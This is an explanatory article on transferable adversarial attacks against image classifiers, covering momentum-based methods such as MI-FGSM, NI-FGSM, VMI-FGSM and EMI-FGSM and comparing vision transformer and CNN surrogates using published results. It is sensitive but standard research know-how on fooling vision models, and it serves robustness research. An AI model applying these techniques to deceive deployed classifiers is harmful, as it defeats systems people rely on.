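# Transferable adversarial attacks from vision transformer surrogates, and why momentum methods designed for CNNs fall short on them

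## What is a transfer attack, and how does momentum help one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually a faint, noise-like pattern over the whole picture. A person still sees a washing machine, for example, but the classifier outputs another label. Random noise seldom has this effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

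A transfer attack works because an image made to fool one model often fools another. The attacker can compute the change on their own model, the surrogate, without access to the model they want to fool, the target, and then give the finished image to the target. Most of the standard methods use momentum, a technique borrowed from the training of neural networks. Their inventors designed and tested them on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which dominated image recognition until about 2020. Vision transformers (ViTs), a newer family with a different internal structure, now serve as surrogates too, but researchers disagree about how well the older methods work on them.

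### The threat model

In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to the surrogate model, including its architecture, weights and gradients, but has no access to the target and cannot query it while building the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering more than a hundred attacks, distinguishes transfer attacks from two other ways of attacking a model without access to its internals. Score-based attacks use the target's output scores to search for a perturbation, while decision-based attacks use only its predicted labels. Both need to query the target repeatedly.

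Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $J(x, y)$ for the surrogate's loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The attacker looks for the image that makes this loss as large as possible without straying too far from the original:

$$x^{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; J(x', y)$$

The expression $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16, or 16/255 when values are scaled to between 0 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at or below 16 because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

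The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that a model $f$ misclassifies. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of such images,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. When $f$ is the surrogate itself, the figure is the white-box success; when $f$ is another model, it measures transfer. Any wrong label counts. (Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, are a harder problem, and the 2026 benchmark allows them 300 steps instead of ten.) The formula also counts mistakes that the model would have made on the clean image, so the choice of test images matters. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the paper that introduced the momentum method, used 1,000 images that all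 seven of their models classified correctly.

### From one step to ten

The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived it from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The sum grows most if every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The limit $\epsilon$ stays fixed however large $n$ is. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see individually add up to a large change in the output.

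Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave linearly enough near a given image for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss standing in for the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps the sign of each gradient component and discards its size. The attack takes one forward pass through the network to compute the prediction and its loss, and one backward pass to compute the gradient at the input.

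Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterated attack (I-FGSM). It takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\right)\right\}$$

Clipping pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. With $\epsilon = 16$, their recipe gave 20 steps of one unit each. Later work mostly divides $\epsilon$ evenly over $T$ steps, so $\alpha = \epsilon / T$.

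Ten small steps beat one large step on the surrogate, but not always on other models. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a CNN, and tested the resulting images on three other CNNs. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
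| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM fooled its surrogate every time, but it transferred worse than single-step FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings of surrogate and target among these four networks. It transferred better in the other two, both with Inception v3 as the target.

Dong and colleagues explain it in terms of model training. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear over the whole budget, and where that fails the perturbation "underfits" the surrogate. I-FGSM "overfits" it, because it climbs the surrogate's loss greedily and ends on a poor local maximum specific to that network. Models trained on the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries, and near almost any image there may be small regions where one model errs and the others do not. A greedy climb easily gets stuck in one of these regions. In the experiments, I-FGSM's success on the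 targets gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten, which fits this explanation. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) reports the same decline with another CNN, VGG-16, as the surrogate.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compare crafting an adversarial example to training a network. The perturbed image corresponds to the parameters being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and the target models to the test data. White-box success then corresponds to the training score, and transfer to generalisation. The analogy has been productive because it suggests trying methods that help networks generalise, such as better optimisers or more varied data, on attacks.

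### Adding momentum

Momentum is the optimiser half of that programme. In place of the latest gradient alone, the attack follows a running sum of all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues called the result MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, and won both attack contests at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017 with it. Each iteration has two parts. First the gradient at the current image, $d_t = \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)$, joins the sum:

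$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad g_0 = 0$$

Then the image moves by the sign of the sum, followed by the usual clipping:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The denominator is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of raw gradients varies considerably between iterations, and a single large one could otherwise dominate the sum. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old sum carries over at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, which with a single step is FGSM. At $\mu = 1$, the usual value, every past gradient keeps its full weight.

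Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient over four steps is 3, 2, −1 and −1, in some tiny unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice and down twice, so it finishes where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running sum in MI-FGSM is 3, 5, 4 and 3, which is always positive, so the pixel moves up four times. Momentum has overridden the two negative values, which is useful if they were a quirk of the surrogate but not if they were sound information about the current image. Later papers use the term "stale momentum" for the second case.

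Dong and colleagues argued that momentum steadies the direction of the updates and so carries the image past the small humps and pockets in the loss where I-FGSM stops. To support this, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is higher the more closely their directions agree. The average over 1,000 images was higher with momentum than without it.

That is rather thin support for the causal claim, because a running sum changes slowly by construction and would raise the similarity whether or not this is why transfer improves. The paper also offers another explanation, that steadier signs make the perturbation larger overall as measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). With ten steps of 1.6 units, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if its sign never flips. So MI-FGSM may transfer better because it finds a better direction, or in part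 because it uses more of the allowed perturbation. The cosine measurement is consistent with both explanations. The improvement itself is not in doubt, since momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer success rate in most pairings. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies the running sum in MI-FGSM as heavy-ball momentum, a classical optimisation technique, and repeats the original explanation that it stabilises the direction of the sign.

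Three refinements from the CNN era recur in nearly every later comparison.

NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, replaces heavy-ball momentum with Nesterov momentum. It computes each new gradient at $x_t^{adv} + \alpha \mu g_t$, the point where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the image, so that the gradient can correct the momentum before the step.

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) introduces VMI-FGSM, which adds variance tuning to MI-FGSM. At each iteration, VMI-FGSM averages the gradients at 20 random points around the current image and subtracts the gradient at the image itself. It adds this difference, called the gradient variance, to the gradient of the next iteration. Attacks made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 71.7% of the time, up from 43.6% with MI-FGSM.

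*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces EMI-FGSM, which also averages gradients at neighbouring points but samples them along the direction of the previous iteration's average gradient. With 11 points, the same transfer reached 72.7%, compared with 44.5% for MI-FGSM and 51.9% for NI-FGSM in the same experiment.

Part of the two averaging methods' advantage comes from extra computation. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step and EMI-FGSM computes 11, while MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM compute one each.

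### How a vision transformer processes an image

These update rules depend on the surrogate's architecture only through the gradient, which is backpropagated through different layers in a ViT than in a CNN.

The transformer was first developed for text, which it processes as a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Its model, ViT, cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a word. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values in each patch into a vector, called the patch's token. The model adds a class token at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the image, and uses its final state to make the prediction. It also adds a learned position embedding to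 every token, because the network would otherwise have no information about where each patch was in the image.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in the common ViT-Base model. Each block does two things in turn:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the whole set of tokens after block $\ell$. MSA, multi-head self-attention, is where tokens exchange information. In each head the network computes three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares each query with every key and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

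$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(q k^\top / \sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in ViT-Base. The matrix $A$ is the attention map, a 197 by 197 table of weights that determine how much each token contributes to every other token's output. Each block in ViT-Base has 12 parallel heads, each with its own attention map, and combines their outputs.

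The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard range before it enters the attention or the MLP. The additions at the end of both equations are residual connections, which add each part's output to its input. They matter for an attack because each one gives the gradient two routes in the backward pass, one through the attention or the MLP and one around it.

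A CNN instead uses convolution, which slides a small window, often 3 by 3, across the image and applies the same learned weights at every position. Each output depends only on its immediate surroundings, so a CNN needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. A ViT can do this in its first block, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data because it has little of the locality and two-dimensional structure built into a CNN.

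CNNs and ViTs also differ in how their feature grids change with depth. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, reduces the image to a 56 by 56 grid early on, then repeatedly halves the grid's height and width while widening the feature vectors. A ViT with 16 by 16 pixel patches keeps a 14 by 14 grid throughout, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers*.

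How many separate differences there are became clear when Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Visformer*, converted a small ViT into ResNet-50 piece by piece. It took eight changes. They averaged the features over the whole image in place of using a class token, embedded the patches gradually and not in one cut, and divided the network into stages of shrinking resolution. They exchanged layer normalisation for batch normalisation, which standardises features across a batch of images, inserted 3 by 3 convolutions and dropped the position embeddings. Only then did they replace self-attention with convolution, and last they adjusted depth and width. When a perturbation fails to pass from a ViT to a CNN, any of the eight could have a part in it. Attention is the obvious suspect but not the only one. (Residual connections are not on the list, because ResNets have them too.)

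Several models used as targets combine features of CNNs and transformers. Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Swin Transformer*) restricts attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches and shifts the windows between layers so that neighbouring windows connect. It also merges patches in deeper layers, which gives it the same sequence of resolutions as a typical CNN. Heo and colleagues' PiT is a ViT with two pooling layers that shrink the token grid. Visformer, the network produced by the eight-step conversion, borrows the most from CNNs. According to *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023), it uses convolutional blocks in its early part and self-attention in its last two stages, with batch normalisation and average pooling throughout. Attack papers generally count all of these models as transformers, so an average over "ViT targets" usually includes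 networks with substantial CNN components.

### The usual test

Most results in this field come from one experimental recipe, which goes back to Dong and colleagues. The researcher takes 1,000 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or from a compatible set. The budget is 16/255, the attack runs for ten steps of 1.6/255, and the decay factor is 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, keep to it with a ViT surrogate and seven targets: four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) along with PiT, Visformer and Swin. The 2026 benchmark uses the same eight networks, by default with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. From that CNN, the attacks described so far reach these success rates, in percent:

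| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 23.4 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 43.1 | 56.2 | 53.1 |

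Perturbations from ResNet-50 transfer much more easily to other CNNs than to the plain ViT, and success rates on architectures between the two are mostly intermediate. Momentum improves transfer over I-FGSM on every target. Its advantage over single-step FGSM is modest here, at 3.3 points on VGG-16 and 2.6 on the ViT, whereas Dong and colleagues found about 20 points on two of three targets with an Inception v3 surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, much of momentum's benefit comes from recovering the transferability lost by iterating.

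Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the step count, step size and decay factor for seven attacks on a VGG-16 surrogate, using 10,000 images. At the usual setting, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. With each attack at its own best setting, they averaged 51.6% and 56.7%, which narrowed the gap from 19.5 points to 5.1. VMI-FGSM kept a clear lead at 73.8%. Ten steps is close to the worst case for I-FGSM but suits MI-FGSM well, so a comparison at ten steps partly measures how well that step count suits each method.

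## Do perturbations made on vision transformers transfer poorly?

Nearly every transfer rate quoted so far is for perturbations made on a CNN surrogate. Researchers disagree about how well perturbations made on ViTs transfer. Some assume that they transfer poorly, and others that they transfer better than those made on CNNs.

A perturbation made on a ViT could be said to transfer poorly if it fools other models much less often than it fools that ViT, less often than a perturbation made on a CNN does, or less often than one made by a better attack on the same ViT would. An attacker choosing a surrogate cares most about the comparison with CNNs, while someone designing a new attack cares about the room for improvement, and a single low transfer rate does not answer both questions.

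### The measurements of 2021

Mahmood and colleagues knew of no large study of transfer between CNNs and ViTs when they ran their own for *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021). In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues summarise that study as concluding that ViT perturbations do not transfer well to CNNs, and they try to address this weakness.

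Naseer and colleagues also cite Shao and colleagues' *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) as evidence that large ViTs make weak surrogates. However, Shao and colleagues ran single-step FGSM at several perturbation budgets and found that examples made on ViTs transferred better to other models. At large budgets, the ViT examples could even be stronger than the CNN ones. They attributed this to ViTs relying less on high-frequency patterns, the fine detail in an image. They also found that examples transfer well between models of similar structure, whether ViTs or CNNs. FGSM has no momentum, so these results do not settle how MI-FGSM behaves, but they show that early findings on ViT transfer were mixed. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) tested a new attack on eight ViTs and seven CNNs. It concluded that perturbations transfer even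 between very different architectures, and that ViTs and CNNs may be less different than one might suspect.

The momentum figures from Naseer and colleagues are the most useful of that year because they cover both ViT and CNN surrogates on the same images. The ViT surrogates were three DeiT models trained on ImageNet alone: DeiT-T (5 million parameters), DeiT-S (22 million) and DeiT-B (86 million). The CNN surrogates were VGG-19 and MNASNet, a small network designed for phones. Naseer and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with the usual budget and step count on 5,000 images that ResNet-50 and a small ViT both classified correctly, and counted how often the target's predicted label changed. The averages below are unweighted means over the targets, in percent.

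| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | Average of four CNNs | Average of five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (CNN) | 47.0 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 27.3 |
| MNASNet (CNN) | 54.3 | 64.1 | 52.1 | 38.5 |
| DeiT-T | 45.6 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 71.8 |
| DeiT-S | 45.1 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 72.8 |
| DeiT-B | 44.7 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 65.4 |

The DeiT surrogates trail the CNN surrogates by three to seven points on the CNN targets but lead by at least 27 on the transformer targets. So in these data, the claim that ViTs are worse surrogates than CNNs is true by a small margin for CNN targets and false for transformer targets. Some transformer pairings come close to white-box success. For example, DeiT-T fooled ViT-S, which has nearly the same design but separately trained weights, 96.4% of the time.

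Momentum also works on these ViTs. Naseer and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM without momentum, from the same surrogates. Adding momentum raised DeiT-B's average on the four CNNs from 25.6% to 45.4%, a gain of about 20 points, and MNASNet's from 33.0% to 52.1%, a gain of about 19. VGG-19 is left out of this comparison because six of its nine PGD figures exactly match its single-step figures, probably because of a copying error. Any particular weakness momentum may have on ViTs does not appear in this experiment as a smaller gain over plain iteration.

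### ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 side by side

Four years later, Liu and colleagues opened their paper on redundancy in ViTs with the opposite premise. They wrote that many studies had observed adversarial examples made on ViTs transferring better than those made on CNNs, and that CNN examples have great difficulty fooling ViTs. They cite two earlier papers for this and report no results of their own from a CNN surrogate, since all three surrogates in their main comparison are transformers.

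The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides the missing half of the comparison by running MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, against the same networks and at the same settings. Success rates are in percent.

| Target | MI-FGSM from ViT-B/16 (Liu and colleagues) | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97.4 (surrogate) | 14.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 99.9 (surrogate) |
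| VGG-16 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| PiT | 40.4 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 42.0 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 55.0 | 28.1 |

Perturbations made on the ViT do transfer poorly compared with their white-box success. They fooled the ViT itself 97.4% of the time and the seven other models 47.9% on average, a drop of about 50 points. (Liu and colleagues report an average of 54.1% because they include the surrogate.) The drop for ResNet-50 is larger, from 99.9% to 34.3%. A large gap between white-box success and transfer is normal for MI-FGSM and is not specific to ViTs.

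The ViT surrogate leads by only 0.5 to 4.8 points on the three CNNs attacked using both surrogates, but by 16 to 27 points on PiT, Visformer and Swin.

The two columns use different images, though. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues used the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set. A random draw will include some images that VGG-16 or MobileNet-v2 misclassifies without any perturbation, and these count as successful attacks, so the half-point lead on VGG-16 is not meaningful.

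The larger leads, of 16 to 27 points, are unlikely to be an artefact of the random images. Both papers also ran three newer attacks from a ViT surrogate: TGR and FPR, which were designed for ViTs, and Liu and colleagues' own method. Averaged over the seven targets, TGR did 4.6 points better on the benchmark's images than on the random ones, FPR did 8.2 points better, and Liu and colleagues' method did equally well on both. The random images therefore do not seem to inflate the success of attacks from a ViT. This check is indirect, because targets' mistakes on clean images matter more when the success rate is low, as it is for plain MI-FGSM.

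### The asymmetry between the two directions

The table also shows a higher success rate for transfer from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 (39.4%) than from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 (14.5%).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, measured transfer from CNNs to vision transformers and the reverse on one image set. They don't report results for plain MI-FGSM, but they do for a close variant, GI-MI, which takes several large trial steps to build up momentum and then attacks from the original image. GI-MI fooled ViT-B/16 20.4% of the time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and fooled Inception-v3 66.6% of the time with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The other six attacks in the comparison also transferred better from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3, by 27 to 50 percentage points.

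Those tables also allow a cleaner comparison of surrogates than the one pieced together from two papers, because the images, budget and attack are the same. The figures below are GI-MI success rates, in percent, against CNN targets.

| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | MobileNet-v2 | PNASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100.0 (itself) | 59.7 | 56.3 | 67.6 | 76.5 | 58.4 |
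| ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 99.0 | 65.8 | 81.3 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 75.5 |
| Swin-T | 49.5 | 60.7 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 81.6 | 63.0 |

As a surrogate, ViT-B/16 beats Inception-v3 on all five targets they share. It is roughly even with ResNet-50, winning by 6 to 16 points on Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and PNASNet, and losing narrowly on VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. It loses heavily only on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Another ResNet is the obvious surrogate when the attacker knows that the target is a ResNet, but this table gives no reason to avoid the ViT when the target's architecture is unknown.

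The asymmetry, in which transformers make good surrogates but hard targets, is partly specific to ViT-B/16, which is hard to fool from most other architectures, including other transformers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, MI-FGSM perturbations made on PiT fooled ViT-B/16 only 26.6% of the time, and those made on Swin only 21.3%. Perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled PiT 40.4% of the time and Swin 55.0%. Swin is also not a strong surrogate. Its MI-FGSM perturbations fooled the four CNNs 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 49.5% for ViT-B/16 and 48.3% for PiT.

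Results on two further targets in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* suggest that a target does not need attention for attacks from a ViT to transfer well to it. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP cut the image into patches as a ViT does, but mix the patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. GI-MI fooled them 89.8% and 96.7% of the time with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, compared with 41.7% and 31.1% with ResNet-50. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how CNNs and transformers extract information. Patches seem to be a more specific explanation, since ViT-B/16 and both targets use them. However, the training recipes of these three networks may also be more similar to each other than to ResNet-50's, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

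### Why the findings disagree

The findings conflict mostly because studies test on different target models. A ViT surrogate transfers worse than a CNN surrogate when the targets are all CNNs and the CNN surrogate comes from a related family, but it usually transfers better when results are averaged over a mix of CNNs and transformers.

The first result that troubled Naseer and colleagues was that perturbations from DeiT-B did not generalise better than those from DeiT-T. They had expected them to, because DeiT-B has about 17 times as many parameters and richer features. The size of the effect depends on the attack. With single-step FGSM, average success on the four CNNs fell from 37.0% for DeiT-T to 30.7% for DeiT-B. With PGD it rose slightly, from 22.3% to 25.6%. With momentum it hardly changed on the CNNs, from 45.7% to 45.4%, but fell by an average of six points on the transformer targets.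 DeiT-B did much worse than DeiT-T on T2T-7, a small transformer, but better on its larger relative T2T-24. These results fit the claim that larger ViTs do not transfer better, but for momentum attacks on CNN targets, it is too strong to say that they transfer worse.

The effect of training data is harder to assess. The DeiT surrogates were trained on ImageNet alone, whereas ViT-B/16 is usually pretrained on a much larger image collection. This could partly explain why ViT-B/16 compares well with CNN surrogates in the 2025 and 2026 results, while DeiT falls slightly behind them in the 2021 results, but that is a guess because none of these experiments varies the training data while holding the architecture fixed.

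There is slight evidence that the target's training affects how well attacks transfer to it. Naseer and colleagues included BiT-ResNet-50, a CNN trained with a stronger recipe, and attacks from every surrogate did 7 to 20 points worse on it than on the ordinary ResNet-152. The two networks also differ in depth, but ResNet-152 was easier to attack despite being deeper. These gaps between the two ResNets are larger than the 3 to 7 points that separate DeiT from the CNN surrogates.

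The dataset can affect transfer even more. In a comparison of medical image classifiers, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that perturbations made on one ViT fooled the other ViTs between 91.1% and 93.4% of the time, averaged over several attacks that included MI-FGSM. Transfer among the CNNs was less uniform, and ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool. White-box success for the iterative attacks was at least 97.7%, only a few points above the ViT-to-ViT transfer rates. On ImageNet, the gap for MI-FGSM from PiT to ViT-B/16 is almost 70 points. The medical figures cover transfer only within each family, not from ViTs to CNNs.

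A recent result that seems to revive the case against ViTs comes from a different kind of attack. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual constraint. The attack keeps the change above a limit and tries to preserve the prediction:

$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the original and the altered image, and $\epsilon_l$ is the minimum distance. With large enough changes, the image becomes coloured noise that people cannot label, yet the surrogate still assigns it the original label with full confidence. Transfer in this setting means that a second network also assigns the original label.

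Borji used an iterative attack with momentum to make such images on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with two CNNs (ResNet-18 and VGG-11) and a small ViT. At a minimum distance of 12, ResNet-18 kept the label on 13% of the images made on the ViT and VGG-11 on 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. VGG-11 kept the label on half of the images made on ResNet-18, and the other three pairings gave 22% to 25%. Borji concludes that attention models produce the most model-specific examples of this kind.

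This is weak evidence about ordinary transfer attacks, and it could even suggest that ViT perturbations transfer well. A low score here means that the other networks got the image wrong, which an ordinary attacker would count as a success. Much of the effect may also come from general damage to the image. At the largest distance, ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the ViT-made images and 10% of images with the same amount of random noise. The ViT was also unusually small, with 1.8 million parameters, and Borji trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, where it reached 83.2% accuracy compared with 93.5% for ResNet-18. The experiment does suggest that the signal such a ViT relies on to keep its answer can be very specific to that model, but this may not hold for large pretrained ViTs and small perturbations.

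### How much more the same ViT can give

Naseer and colleagues' main point was that plain momentum leaves much of a ViT's transferability unused. They asked whether weak transfer came from weak features in the ViT or from a weak attack. Their self-ensemble method, which attacks the predictions of every block instead of only the last, raised DeiT-B's average on the four CNNs from 45.4% to 71.2%. The low baseline cannot be a fixed limit of the architecture, since the trained ViT blocks were unchanged and only small added modules needed training.

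Liu and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. MI-FGSM averaged 47.9% on the seven other models when ViT-B/16 was the surrogate. PGN, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss and uses nothing specific to transformers, averaged 74.9%, and Liu and colleagues' own method averaged 85.0%.

MI-FGSM falls well short of what a ViT surrogate can deliver, but it falls even further short on ResNet-50. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, PGN from ResNet-50 averaged 75.7% on its seven targets, compared with 34.3% for MI-FGSM. The two surrogates are 14 points apart under MI-FGSM but almost level under the stronger attacks.

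The ViT gains less than ResNet-50 from the refinements of momentum developed for CNNs. On the three CNN targets that both papers share (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), replacing plain MI-FGSM with EMI-FGSM raised the ViT's average from 52.8% to 66.6%, about 14 points, and ResNet-50's from 49.6% to 76.9%, about 27 points. VMI-FGSM added 7 points for the ViT and 15 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 went from slightly behind the ViT under MI-FGSM to ten points ahead under EMI-FGSM. The papers used different image sets, which could account for part of that final gap, but each gain was measured within a single set.

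## Can momentum go stale on a transformer?

With the usual decay factor of 1, every gradient in MI-FGSM's running sum keeps its full weight until the attack ends, even though the image changes at each step. Momentum is stale when early gradients determine its direction and the gradient at the current image points in a different direction.

If gradients go out of date sooner on a ViT than on a CNN, that might explain why momentum leaves so much of a ViT's transferability unused. This is still a hypothesis, as no one appears to have published measurements of how gradients change from step to step on a ViT surrogate. Experiments on CNNs also suggest that old gradients help transfer more than they harm it.

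### How much weight old gradients keep

Write $\hat d_i$ for the gradient at step $i$ after division by its L1 norm, counting steps from 0. Substituting the momentum update into itself repeatedly gives the running sum after $T$ steps:

$$g_T = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \mu^{\,T-1-i}\, \hat d_i$$

The newest gradient has weight 1, the one before it $\mu$, the one before that $\mu^2$, and so on. Its share of the total weight is therefore

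$$\frac{1}{1 + \mu + \dots + \mu^{T-1}} = \frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu^T} \quad (\mu \neq 1)$$

and simply $1/T$ when $\mu = 1$. The attack uses only the sign of the sum, so these relative shares are all that matters. Over ten steps they come to:

| Decay factor | Newest gradient | Oldest gradient | First five gradients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 6% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
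| 1.2 | 4% | 20% | 71% |

With a momentum decay factor of 0.5, a gradient loses half its weight at every step. With a factor of 0.9, losing half takes about six and a half steps, which is most of a ten-step attack. With a factor above 1, older gradients count more than newer ones.

A single pixel shows what this does to the image. Suppose its normalised gradient is +1 for six steps and −1 for the last four, and each step moves the pixel by 1.6/255. The running sum from the sixth step onwards is:

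| Decay factor | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Final change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +16/255 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 3.22 | 1.90 | 0.71 | −0.36 | +12.8/255 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | −0.02 | −1.01 | −1.50 | −1.75 | +3.2/255 |

With a decay factor of 1, the update direction never reverses, so the pixel moves up ten times and ends at the limit of the budget, even though the last four gradients point down. At 0.9, the direction reverses only on step ten, so the pixel moves up nine times and down once. At 0.5, it reverses on step seven, as soon as the gradient does, and the pixel ends where I-FGSM would leave it.

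With a decay factor of 1, if a pixel's gradients are all the same size and change sign after five or more steps, its update can't reverse direction within a ten-step attack. Real gradients vary in size, so a large late gradient on one pixel can outweigh several small early ones. But MI-FGSM normalises each gradient over the whole image, so a late gradient can be larger than earlier ones at some pixels only if it is smaller at others.

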